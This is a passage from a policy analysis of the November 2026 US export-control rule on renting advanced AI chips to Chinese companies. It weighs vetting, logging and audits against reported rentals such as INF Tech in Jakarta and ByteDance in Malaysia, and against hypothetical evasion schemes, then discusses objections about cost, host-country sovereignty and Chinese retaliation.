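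If an audit proves a violation, BIS can impose a fine of up to twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* reports that BIS's enforcement chief considers this too low to deter anyone. The criticism is fair for a falsified form with no obvious price, but for the Singapore company's $26 million rental, the maximum would be $52 million, or more if BIS counted the price of the chips. Recent penalties suggest that BIS is willing to use its powers. According to Kessler, they rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and a single settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment came to $252 million.

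The November 2026 rule is aimed at countries as well as companies. BIS announced that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and consider consequences including import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips, and a lower status in the US export-control system, which could affect many goods besides chips. It also mentioned putting the foreigners involved on the Entity List and temporarily prohibiting exports to them. The Commerce Secretary can add a country to the five that already need licences for all advanced chips, after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

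The rule's announcement does not define what counts as tolerating evasion. A government that warns providers before inspections clearly does so. It is much less clear whether a government does if its privacy law prevents providers from naming their tenants, or if it has never made a law about rented compute. On a broad reading, Japan would tolerate evasion by leaving its export law as it is. BIS would do better to say in advance what it expects, for example that a host country admit inspectors within 30 days and let them see the names of the largest tenants. The threat against Chinese companies listed in New York worked partly because everyone knew what would end the threat.

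Country-wide penalties also punish organisations that did nothing wrong. Refusing all licences for Thailand would deny chips to Thai hospitals and universities as well as to the provider that turned the inspectors away. The threat is most believable if penalties start with the provider's next shipment and extend to the whole country only if officials protect several offenders. BIS will also find it easier to threaten Thailand than Japan, because American chip companies depend on Japanese materials and machines.

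## Applying the three tools to known and hybrid arrangements

Most of the big Chinese rentals that became known before November 2026 involved real companies signing ordinary contracts. A provider that asked who the tenant was would usually have got a true answer, so even basic vetting would have worked. The tools work less well against a provider that officials suspect of moving chips, and against customers who spread their work over several owners, countries or contracts.

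### INF Tech in Jakarta

INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, a Tom's Hardware summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes how the company gained access to the chips. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres sold 32 racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million, and Indosat keeps them in Jakarta and rents them to INF Tech.

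The racks hold 2,304 chips. At the B200's rating, they total about 83 million TPP, seven times the licensing threshold of 12 million. The version in these racks is slightly faster, which would make it nearly eight times. Tan thinks 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune frontier models but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones. That seems too dismissive, because on the assumptions used earlier for a threshold-sized rental, the chips could do about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, five times what it took to train DeepSeek-V3, and could match the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in seven months.

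Lawyers considered the deal legal when the companies made it, and none of those companies was on the Entity List. The deal is most open to challenge under the 2023 licence requirement for chips "destined to or for" a Chinese company. Aivres reportedly found INF Tech as a customer before Indosat bought the servers, so BIS could argue that Indosat bought them for INF Tech. Under the November 2026 rule, Indosat clearly needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep serving INF Tech. It would also need one for any new chips, because Indonesia is one of the five listed countries.

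Vetting would have identified INF Tech immediately, because it signed the contract in its own name. A test based on nationality might have missed it, since its founder is an American citizen. The founder heads an AI institute at Fudan University, whose representatives reportedly attended the negotiations. Indosat should therefore ask whether university staff will use the chips and check the answer against the login records.

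Checks on tenants would not have covered the server maker, Aivres. Its parent company is one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States blacklisted in 2023, according to PC Gamer. That stake is also below the 50 percent threshold in BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule. Under the November rule, Aivres would have to check Indosat's owners, who include the Hong Kong conglomerate CK Hutchison.

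A log would show how many chips INF Tech used and probably whether it was training a model, but not whether the model was meant for hospitals or an army. INF Tech says it does no military research, and nobody could check that without reading its code and data.

The 32 racks of chips stayed in Jakarta, Indonesia, although PC Gamer wrote that the chips "made their way to China". An audit that only counted chips would have given the site a clean report.

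### Tencent in Japan and Australia

Press accounts describe a $1.2 billion deal that gives Tencent 15,000 B200s through Datasection, a Tokyo-listed provider. Datasection's own announcements show two separate orders, both of which have since changed.

The first contract, for 5,000 B200s in Osaka, was worth $406 million over three years, according to Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025). The second, for a site in Sydney, was worth $800 million, which brings the total to the reported $1.2 billion. The customer then asked for newer chips, and the Sydney contract rose to $891 million plus $74 million for set-up, according to Datasection's *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025). Datasection (2025) ordered 10,000 B300s for that contract.

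In Japan, Datasection moved the project to Inzai, near Tokyo, and ordered 5,080 B300s instead of the B200s. By then it had acquired only 48 of the 625 planned B200 servers, and it expected to use those elsewhere (Datasection's *Notice Regarding the Acquisition of Fixed Assets*, 2026). In July 2026 it was taking delivery of the new servers and still preparing to open (Datasection, 2026).

Fifteen thousand B200s would be 45 times the threshold. A B300 is about 50% faster than a B200 in 4-bit arithmetic, and the EAR score a chip at the bit length that gives the highest result, so the present order comes to roughly 68 times the threshold. Advertised speeds are a poor basis for this calculation because they can be higher than the "dense" speeds that the EAR use. Datasection (2025) advertised its first 5,000 B200s as a cluster of over 100 exaFLOPS (10^20 operations a second) in 4-bit arithmetic,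 which would be 33 times the threshold, but the cluster's dense speed is only 15 times the threshold.

Datasection describes the customer only as one of the world's largest cloud providers. Wccftech reports that the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, identified the customer as Tencent. When Barron's asked, Datasection's chief executive answered, "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable.

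On the usual reading of the old rules, the orders were lawful. But BIS has a stronger argument here than in Jakarta that the provider bought the chips for its tenant. Datasection agreed to build the Sydney cluster exclusively for this customer, and it expected the customer's advance payments to cover just over a quarter of the price of the Inzai servers.

If the customer is Tencent, the rule now covers both sites. Datasection has the 90-day grace period only for a site that was already serving the customer on 19 November. For a site still being equipped, the supplier needs a licence before shipping more servers, though Morrison Foerster says some servers already in transit have a conditional 30-day exemption. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects the rule to hurt Chinese AI in the short term and speed up development of domestic alternatives, according to ServerNews' *Tencent* (2026).

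The contract runs through a third company, NowNaw Japan, which has capital of 10 million yen (about $70,000) and is 90 percent owned by one shareholder. NowNaw was founded on 25 October 2022, 18 days after BIS announced its first controls on AI chips. The timing may well be a coincidence, and using a small intermediary is not improper. But under BIS's 2025 guidance, exporters should check when a buyer was founded, and here that check would have covered only Datasection, because NowNaw bought no chips. Vetting works in this case only if it continues down the chain to the customer. BIS should be given the customer's name even though a confidentiality clause may keep it out of public notices.

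A log could also show what the customer uses the chips for. Datasection moved the site because the customer wanted less delay between sending data and getting a response. Since delay matters a great deal for a chatbot but little for training, at least some of these chips are probably meant for running finished models. Traffic records would confirm or contradict that.

Auditors could compare Datasection's logs with the server counts, prices and suppliers it has announced, because a listed company has to publish its large orders. A private company in the same business publishes none of these details. Datasection's first order works out at $3.09 per chip-hour, which is a plausible market price.

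### ByteDance and Alibaba in Southeast Asia

ByteDance's reported 36,000 B200s in Malaysia are 108 times the threshold. Aivres supplied the servers, as well as the racks in Jakarta. A regulator looking for patterns might therefore learn more from the order books of a few server makers than from any single provider.

The rental was lawful on the usual reading, though the same argument about chips bought for a tenant applies. The November rule covers the rental, and new chips for the site need a licence because the site is in Malaysia. Vetting should be easy even if a subsidiary signed the contract, since it is public knowledge that ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing.

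Logging matters more, because ByteDance could claim the exemption for recommender systems, and the provider would have to show which chips run only those systems. Demand for video recommendations rises and falls with the viewers' day, so an auditor would have reason to ask about chips that are just as busy at four in the morning. There may be an innocent explanation, since a company can retrain its recommender overnight. To check, the auditor could ask to see which jobs ran on a few randomly chosen chips on past dates, which would be much stronger evidence than what is running on the day of the visit.

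Tan reports that Alibaba trained models in Southeast Asia but gives no chip count. A run of 10^25 operations in 90 days would need about four times the threshold, so Alibaba probably exceeded it if it trained a large recent model in one place. Alibaba also sells cloud services in the region, so vetting has to establish whether it is the tenant, the owner of the servers or both. Any servers it owns needed a licence regardless of chip count, whereas rented servers needed none until November 2026 and now need one only above the threshold.

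Nvidia has put its own pressure on such providers, reportedly telling foreign cloud companies that at least 51 percent of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). This requirement would be a serious problem for a provider with one huge Chinese tenant. But it doesn't cap how much compute a provider can rent to Chinese companies. A provider with $2 billion in revenue could still rent them nearly $1 billion worth.

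### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). US officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips, which Megaspeed denies. If chips did go to China without a licence, that was illegal regardless of quantity, and had been since long before the November rule. Officials have not said how many chips they suspect were involved, so the number cannot be compared with the threshold.

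The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) sets out the American account. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

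In December 2025, Megaspeed said BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected or reviewed it over six months and found no evidence of violations (China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026)). Nvidia also says a thorough investigation debunked the smuggling claims. But Singapore was still investigating the company in November 2026, when Megaspeed announced a review of its export practices (The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026)).

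These statements can all be true. An inspection can show that the chips in a building are the right ones, but inspectors can't tell whether any are missing without a full list of what the company bought. The sales records that the Commerce Department requested from Nvidia may matter more than the visit. Companies should be careful about presenting an inspection that found nothing as proof of innocence, as should officials about treating a long investigation as proof of guilt.

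Anyone vetting Megaspeed would have struggled to establish who controlled it. Singapore's police warned the former chief executive for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. They also looked into suspected false declarations about server purchases but did not find enough evidence that she had broken the law. Investigations of the company and six other people continue.

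A complete log would help, since a chip removed from the building would no longer use electricity there, but Megaspeed would write the log itself. Signed location checks would be better evidence because the suspicion about Megaspeed, unlike those about INF Tech or Tencent, is about where the chips are. Under the November rule, Megaspeed would also need a licence for new chips in Singapore or Malaysia, and it might not find a willing seller.

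### Training at home and renting the rest

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou has 3,000 AI chips of its own in China and rents 700 H100s in Osaka when it needs more. The rented chips come to 0.9 times the threshold. The rental was lawful before November 2026 and probably still needs no licence, however many chips the developer has at home.

The rule adds up compute at "linked data centers", which could include a hybrid cloud that sends its peak work elsewhere. If BIS counted the developer's hall in Hangzhou as linked to the one in Osaka, a rental of 700 chips could need a licence. BIS presumably meant a provider's own sites, but it should state that in the rule.

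Vetting in Osaka would give the provider the tenant's real name and headquarters. The provider would learn nothing about the rest of the job unless it also asked what the rented chips would connect to.

The log could be misleading even if every entry were true. In reinforcement learning, the developer could have the Osaka chips generate answers while the chips in Hangzhou use those answers to update the model. A classifier in Osaka would correctly label the work as inference, although it was part of a training run. The traffic records might give a clue, because the developer has to send updated copies of the model to Osaka repeatedly, each perhaps several hundred gigabytes, whereas an ordinary chatbot can run for weeks on one copy.

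Auditors could inspect the chips in Osaka but would need Beijing's consent to see the others. Even then, China's restrictions on giving data to foreign authorities would make it hard to combine the two sets of records.

If the developer instead rented 5,000 H100s for a few days at a time, it would have 6.6 times the threshold and need a licence.

### A tenant's own servers in a rented hall

In another case, a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary buys 100 servers with 800 B200s and places them in a colocation hall in Osaka. On BIS's reading, such a purchase has needed a licence since November 2023 because the buyer has a Chinese parent. The requirement applies regardless of the threshold, though these servers come to 2.4 times that level.

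The server maker is best placed to vet this customer because it sells the chips. The hall's operator may not know what is in the racks, and it is unclear whether BIS would expect the operator to investigate its customers the way a data centre must.

The operator can still meter each customer's electricity use. Each B200 draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the server, so a cluster at the threshold draws half a megawatt. An operator could ask any customer above that level what it has installed. Many would be running ordinary servers, but asking takes very little effort.

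An audit works well here, since the inspector can trace each serial number to a buyer. Auditing becomes harder if a leasing company owns the servers and leases them to the Chinese company for five years. The buyer then appears to be non-Chinese, and the inspector has to read the lease to find out who uses the machines. BIS could treat the arrangement as compute supplied to a Chinese company and apply the threshold for renting, or it could argue that the leasing company bought the chips for its customer. A lease that gives the customer full control for the whole life of the chips looks much more like a purchase.

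### Splitting a rental between providers

Suppose a developer in Shenzhen rents 300 B200s from each of six unconnected providers in six countries. Each contract is 0.9 times the threshold, and together they are 5.4 times the threshold. Each rental was lawful before the rule and probably remains lawful without a licence, though new chips for sites in the five listed countries may need one.

Even if every provider vetted the developer properly, kept a perfect log and passed an audit, none could see the developer's total computing use, because each provider meters only its own machines and treats its customer list as a trade secret. Asking the tenant about its other contracts would help if the tenant were honest. A dishonest tenant could sign each contract through a different subsidiary, so that two providers comparing customer lists would find no name in common.

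Tan warns that developers can distribute frontier training across clusters to hide its scale, but slow connections between sites make that difficult. A regulator should therefore expect to find split rentals used first for running experiments and finished models, and for generating the answers used in reinforcement learning. Companies also split contracts for ordinary business reasons, such as getting better prices or guarding against outages.

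Detecting the total would require every provider to report its larger customers to one office that adds up the figures. Banking has a precedent for this. From 1934, German banks had to report large loans to the central bank, which told each lender how much the borrower owed in total without naming the other lenders.

Providers would have to start reporting well below the licensing threshold. If they reported every customer above a quarter of that threshold, or 3,000,000 TPP, the Shenzhen developer could use at most 83 B200s at each provider without being reported. It would need 22 providers instead of six, each with its own contract, bills and technical problems. A lower reporting level would make hiding even harder, but providers would also have to report many more small customers.

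The office would also need to know which customers are connected. It could link many openly owned subsidiaries to their parent companies using the register of Legal Entity Identifiers, company codes that financial regulators created after the 2008 crisis. The register would not reveal a private agreement like the one in Vancouver, so the office would also have to look for shared payment accounts, technical contacts and login locations.

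Reports would have to give daily peaks, because 300 chips used in March and another 300 in May do not make a cluster of 600. They would also need a code for the site and contract, so that the office would not count the same 300 chips twice if a provider and its reseller both reported them.

Even perfect pooling would not make this rental illegal. The rule counts compute at one data centre or at linked ones, so BIS would have to add a limit on each customer's total across all providers. It would also have to decide who needs a licence when the sixth contract takes the total over the limit. The fairest approach is probably to notify all six providers and hold them responsible only from then on. To get the reports, BIS could exempt smaller rentals if the provider reports them, much as it exempts American companies in the five countries in return for monthly reports.

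### Renting inside the United States

A Chinese company that rents 1,000 B200s from an American provider in Virginia is renting three times the threshold amount. The arrangement was lawful before November 2026 and probably still is, because no chip leaves the United States.

The tools would work better in Virginia than anywhere abroad. The provider could vet the tenant before opening the account, its billing system already measures use, and a US inspector needs no foreign government's consent. But no export licence requires any of this, and the 2024 proposal on customer identification never became final. An inspector with a valid warrant might find no breach of the export rules in the records.

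The government may still be able to learn what the tenant is doing. Tan points out that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Providers generally say they don't monitor customers' work, though they have the technical ability to. Intelligence collection is no substitute for a licence, however, because officials could learn about a training run without gaining the power to stop it.

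### An American service with a Chinese operator

Foreign cloud companies in China generally work through local partners. The American company supplies the technology and brand, while the Chinese partner runs the service and signs the customer contracts. Suppose such a partner wants 5,000 H200s, 6.6 times the threshold.

Sending the chips to China without a licence was illegal before November 2026 and still is. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications for some chips case by case, with conditions on who may use them remotely. The licence requirement applies despite the American brand, because the chips go to China and a Chinese company operates them.

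The partner would vet the customers and keep the logs. The American company might see how busy the service is without knowing who uses it, and Chinese law could stop the partner from giving the records to BIS. An escorted inspector could count the chips but would probably be unable to verify the customer list.

The same customer might also rent chips from the American company's own site in Singapore. The American company would then know about one account and its partner about the other, so even if the customer used only one brand, there could be nobody who knew how much computing power it rented in total.

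### The cases compared

Under the present rules, all three tools leave the same three gaps. When a rental is split, each tool covers only a part that is lawful on its own, not the total. The tools would work for rentals inside the United States, but the export rules don't require them there. When a job runs partly in China, the provider and the auditor can see only the rented chips, not the part in China.

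| Case | Times the threshold | Vetting | Logging | Audit | Does any tool reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech in Jakarta | 7 | Identifies the tenant | Shows the amount, not the model's purpose | Confirms the chips and contracts | Yes |
| Tencent, as reported, in Inzai and Sydney | 68 | Works if it goes past the intermediary | Shows the amount and probably the type of work | Needs the intermediary's files | Yes |
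| ByteDance in Malaysia | 108 | Identifies the tenant | Tests the recommender exemption | Checks past jobs on sampled chips | Yes |
| Alibaba in Southeast Asia | Unknown, probably above 4 | Separates renting from owning | Shows the amount | Confirms who owns the servers | Yes, if the sites are known |
| Megaspeed (suspected diversion) | Unknown | Weak on who controls the company | Gaps may reveal missing chips | Needs complete sales records | Partly |
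| Rented part of a hybrid job | 0.9 | Identifies the tenant | May mistake training for inference | Covers the rented site | Partly |
| Home part of a hybrid job | Not counted, on the likely reading | No | No | Only with China's consent | None |
| Tenant's own servers in Osaka | 2.4 | Falls mainly to the server maker | Electricity only | Traces serial numbers to the buyer | Yes |
| Split between six providers | 5.4 in total, 0.9 each | Sees each contract alone | Sees each share alone | Sees each site alone | None sees the total |
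| Rental in Virginia | 3 | Possible, but not required | Billing records only | No export rule to check against | None, as the law stands |
| Local partner in China | 6.6 | Depends on the partner | The partner holds the records | Counts chips under escort | Partly, through the chip licence |

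## Objections from cost, sovereignty and competition

BIS could close most of these gaps with better drafting, but that would not satisfy critics who think the United States should leave rented compute alone or only monitor it. Cost is a small part of their case, since checking only the largest renters is fairly cheap. They worry more about losing customers to Chinese clouds, antagonising host countries and Beijing, and giving up a source of leverage and intelligence.

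### The case for control

Supporters first argue, in Tan's summary, that it makes little sense to stop a Chinese company from buying a chip and then let it use the same chip over a network. Representative Mike Lawler, the Republican who sponsored RASA in the House, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in American export controls. The bill has sponsors from both parties in both chambers, including the Democrats Jasmine Crockett and Ron Wyden, according to *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement of the bill by FDD Action, a hawkish advocacy group.

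The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), made the military argument in a letter to Senate leaders, also signed by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network. The letter cites a CSET review of thousands of AI contracts from China's armed forces, in which nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership ties. Refusing only state-owned arms makers would therefore miss most of the suppliers. The review doesn't show that the companies renting the largest clusters are among those suppliers. The letter's more direct example is iFlytek, which gained access to banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers even after the United States had sanctioned it over human rights.

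Supporters also expect these controls to give the United States more bargaining power. A licence to buy H200s is worth less to a Chinese company that can rent B200s in Johor, so closing the rental market would raise the value of every licence the United States grants. Tan thinks this would work best for chips slightly better than China's own. However, a government that bargains with a control may have to give it up and lose the protection it provided.

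The supporters' last argument is that if Chinese developers can use American hardware to match American models sooner and more cheaply, they may take customers from the companies that spent billions developing those models. Nvidia replies that foreign developers who build on its chips stay dependent on American technology. Both claims may be right, because Nvidia and the American model developers have different interests. A chip maker gains from every developer that needs chips, including its American customers' rivals. The commercial argument is the supporters' weakest, since it strengthens Beijing's complaint that Washington uses national security as a cover for trade policy.

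### Whether customers would move to Chinese clouds

Charles Mok argued in The Diplomat in July 2026 that broad restrictions could push legitimate customers in third countries off American infrastructure and onto Chinese alternatives, according to Gear Live's *The US Is Reportedly Drafting a Rule* (2026). Suppose a bank in Bangkok wants to rent 200 chips. A provider with Nvidia hardware asks who owns the bank and takes six weeks to approve it, while Huawei Cloud opens an account the same day. The bank's engineers then write their software for Huawei's chips, and a few years later switching back would cost too much.

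American cloud companies made much the same argument against the AI Diffusion Rule in early 2025. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that countries facing limits on American chips would turn to China, and Oracle's Ken Glueck predicted that the rule would give Chinese competitors most of the world market. Marc Seal, chief executive of the AI company Sortium, writes in DC Journal that an American retreat would give Huawei Southeast Asia's data centres and their software and technical standards. But Seal objects to refusing customers rather than supervising them, and he wants the government to fund auditors and standardise reports on chips and logins.

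For now, China has few chips to send abroad. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. Bloomberg reported that September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. A 910C has roughly 80 percent of an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so the planned output equals about 480,000 H100s. Even if Huawei exported none of these chips, they would provide less computing power than the lowest estimate of what Chinese firms already rent abroad.

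In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips, but the government withdrew the statement almost at once. Even if all the chips were 910Cs, they would have amounted to about 3 percent of ByteDance's reported cluster in Malaysia. Alibaba's cloud is not an easy alternative either, because Alibaba needs a US licence to buy advanced Nvidia chips for its data centres anywhere in the world.

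The November rule may delay the diversion Mok fears. Chinese companies that lose access to rented chips will compete for Huawei's, leaving fewer for buyers in Bangkok. But their orders will also help pay for Huawei's next factories, so the shortage will protect American providers for a few years at most. Tan notes that analysts expect Southeast Asia's colocation market to grow 42 percent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years, which gives Huawei a good reason to want a share of it.

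The limit on rentals covers only large customers from embargoed countries, so it will never apply to the Bangkok bank. The separate licence requirement for Thailand and four other countries is more likely to drive away ordinary customers, because it applies even to a server for a Thai hospital.

### The advantage for American providers

The exemption for American-headquartered companies in that five-country requirement could also give American cloud firms an advantage over other operators (The Nation Thailand, *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19*, 2026).

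The advantage could be large. If a Malaysian provider waits 90 days for a licence to import 1,000 B200s, it loses about $6.5 million in revenue at $3 per chip-hour. An American competitor nearby can start renting out its chips immediately and win some of the customers who won't wait.

BIS can reasonably defend favouring American companies, since it can inspect and punish them far more easily than Malaysian ones. But American ownership does not make a company careful about its tenants. BIS could offer the same exemption to any provider, American or foreign, that accepts audits and keeps a reliable log, much as its 2024 programme for approved data centres did.

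### What host countries lose

A host country that accepts American controls may lose tenants, investment and some authority over activity within its borders. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of the region's capacity at roughly 32 to 63 percent. The wide range suggests that nobody knows the true share, but even the low estimate is nearly a third of the region's capacity.

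Malaysia has a great deal at stake. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, about $30 billion (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This is one anonymous person's guess, but lenders were also nervous. Bankers said that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Teoh was writing three days before BIS announced the rule, so the smuggling investigations and rumours of new controls had already done some of the damage. The day after the announcement, shares in the Malaysian company MN Holdings fell by as much as 19 percent (EconoTimes, 2026, *Malaysian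 Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule*).

The Malaysian government has nevertheless mostly cooperated. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that operators should comply and that the rule would give investors "clear direction" (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also planned to ask Washington how the licences would work and what the rule meant for services to third parties. He was firmer about accusations that tenants had re-exported chips, saying that Malaysia had received no evidence and wanted to see shipping documents. A day later, a deputy minister promised to review chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs officers (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

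Malaysia went further on 24 November, when the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies. The trade ministry arranged for data centre operators to be told not to host those companies, lease them space or serve them. It was asking businesses in Malaysia to follow an American list, which is close to what critics mean by a loss of sovereignty.

A Malaysian law could solve part of this problem. Before the US rule appeared, Malaysia's government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of powerful chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Under such a law, Malaysian inspectors could demand tenant files. The United States would have to trust their work but would no longer need to send its own officials into every building.

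Singapore's government said it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang (2026), *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Digital minister Josephine Teo said the authorities would seek "trusted access" to AI infrastructure for legitimate businesses (Ng (2026), *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). By 18 November, Singapore and the US had agreed to follow up on arrangements for such access (CNA (2026), *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*).

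Singapore also complains about a lack of reciprocity. Ng reports that its home affairs ministry said the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving the American server supplier Super Micro. A government that wants other countries to accept its inspectors should respond to their requests for help.

Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said on 27 November that the government had prepared three measures in response to the controls (Antara News, *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls*, 2026). Four days later, Antara News reported that the United States was ready to set up secure AI export cooperation with Indonesia (*US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia*, 2026). Indonesia and Singapore may therefore both negotiate some form of access, which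 would soften the rule without changing its text.

Thai officials sounded relaxed about the rule. The Board of Investment expected no effect on the country because its main digital investors are American (Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026)). The finance ministry thought chips might take longer to arrive but that the rule would help put Thai data centres in order, according to the Thai news site Posttoday (2026).

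The Thai research institute TDRI was more worried. According to a December 2026 article by Bangkokbiznews, it saw risks to data centre projects worth 750 billion baht (roughly $23 billion) and sorted the projects by their dependence on the technology and their closeness to Chinese companies. This seems more useful than a forecast for the whole country, because an American company's site near Bangkok and one built for a single Chinese tenant have very different prospects.

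Brazil is on the five-country list, and its largest planned data centre, in the north-eastern state of Ceará, is for TikTok. Because TikTok's parent is Chinese, advanced chips it bought for the site would have needed a US licence even before November. Japan is not on the list, so a Japanese provider can keep buying chips freely unless it serves large Chinese tenants, as Datasection reportedly does. The Japanese government therefore has much less to negotiate about than Brazil's.

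Washington can reply that it is controlling American chips, and that any country is free to build data centres with other chips. That is legally sound, but so few Chinese chips are for sale that a host country has little choice. The Southeast Asian governments' cooperation so far is good evidence that American leverage works, but not that they consider the rule fair. They have also mostly agreed to easy things, such as shunning blacklisted companies, and opening tenant files to American inspectors would be a much harder test of their cooperation.

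### Retaliation from Beijing

China has already retaliated against one extension of American export controls. Ten days after BIS published its Affiliates Rule in September 2025, China announced controls on rare earths, the metals used in the strong magnets inside electric motors and guided weapons. The controls covered some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value, much as American rules cover foreign products that contain American chips. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, according to Tan, so the threat was serious. The two governments then suspended their measures for a year.

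That truce was due to end about a week before BIS announced the remote access rule. China's commerce ministry objected the next day and promised countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way" (quoted in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law to govern business between other countries (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Neither statement named a specific measure. Both came days before a meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump (Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026), which gave both sides a reason to sound tough and leave room for a deal.

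The events of 2025 are imperfect evidence of what China will do now. American tariffs also helped provoke the rare-earth controls. The Affiliates Rule affected thousands of companies that buy many kinds of goods, while the remote access rule mainly affects a few large AI developers and lets BIS approve their rentals. But those developers matter a great deal to Beijing.

Retaliation would also hurt people outside the AI industry. If China restricted magnet exports because a data centre in Johor lost a tenant, a car factory in Ohio could have to stop production. Supporters who want more bargaining power have to accept that China has some too, and that last time the United States suspended its new rule for a year to restore rare earth supplies. A provider may hesitate to spend money on vetting and logging if it expects governments to cancel the rule at the next summit.

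### Losing leverage and sight

A provider can cut off access to chips it rents out, which is impossible once chips are sold. In their December 2023 comment to BIS, Heim and Egan argued that a complete ban on renting would waste this advantage by pushing China to develop its own technology and sending other customers to countries with fewer rules.

One proposal was to vet renters above a high compute threshold and refuse that much compute only to companies of concern, such as those on the Entity List. For smaller rentals, American providers would report every six months how much compute they sold to each region. A sudden rise in small Chinese rentals might mean that developers were splitting up large jobs, or sending minor work abroad to free their own chips for training. If AI models became dangerous, the government could quickly extend the restrictions to more customers.

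This is a good argument against an early ban, but it has three weaknesses. A provider can't take back a model that the tenant has already downloaded, so cutting off a developer after its training run achieves little. The provider also holds the power to cut off access, and many large Chinese rentals are with foreign companies that want to keep the business. Finally, the plan depends on officials noticing when to tighten controls. Heim and Egan expected American developers to reach each new level of ability first and to report their safety tests to the government, under an order that President Trump has since revoked.

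It may be time to tighten controls anyway. Heim and Egan wrote that the models of 2023 had not yet been shown to pose significant national security risks. In 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to transfer two of its models to any foreigner. If officials consider American models that sensitive, it is hard to argue that Chinese companies should be allowed to train similar ones on American chips without oversight.

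Tan adds that the United States can use this leverage only once, because Chinese companies that lose their rented chips will invest in domestic ones, making a later threat to cut them off less effective. That is true of a ban, but under a licence BIS can approve 2,000 chips this year, refuse an increase next year and approve it after that, so the tenant still has something to lose.

Renting also gives American intelligence agencies a chance to watch what Chinese developers build. But the agencies can demand data most easily from American providers, and Chinese firms seem to avoid American data centres for that reason. The agencies may therefore lose little information if rentals from an independent Malaysian provider end. They would probably learn more under a licence that required logs than they did from the unregulated market, although tenants who know about the logs will be more careful.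 Host governments may also see a log sent to Washington as spying, which is another reason to let a local agency or an independent custodian hold the details.

### Whether the rentals are too small to matter

Tan reports doubts that individual rentals are large enough to worry about, using INF Tech's 2,300 chips as the example. Many rentals probably are that size or smaller. But under the assumptions used earlier for a threshold-sized rental, ByteDance's reported 36,000 B200s could perform 10^26 operations, California's mark for a frontier model, in about 36 days. The objection therefore supports a size threshold that exempts small renters, but it doesn't support having no controls at all.

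There is a better version of the objection that looks at the total. Suppose China lost all its rented chips, which the Institute for Progress puts at about 24 percent of its AI compute. If training methods improve sixfold a year, the remaining 76 percent could soon do the work that all of it does now:

ln(1 ÷ 0.76) ÷ ln 6 ≈ 0.15 years, or a little under two months

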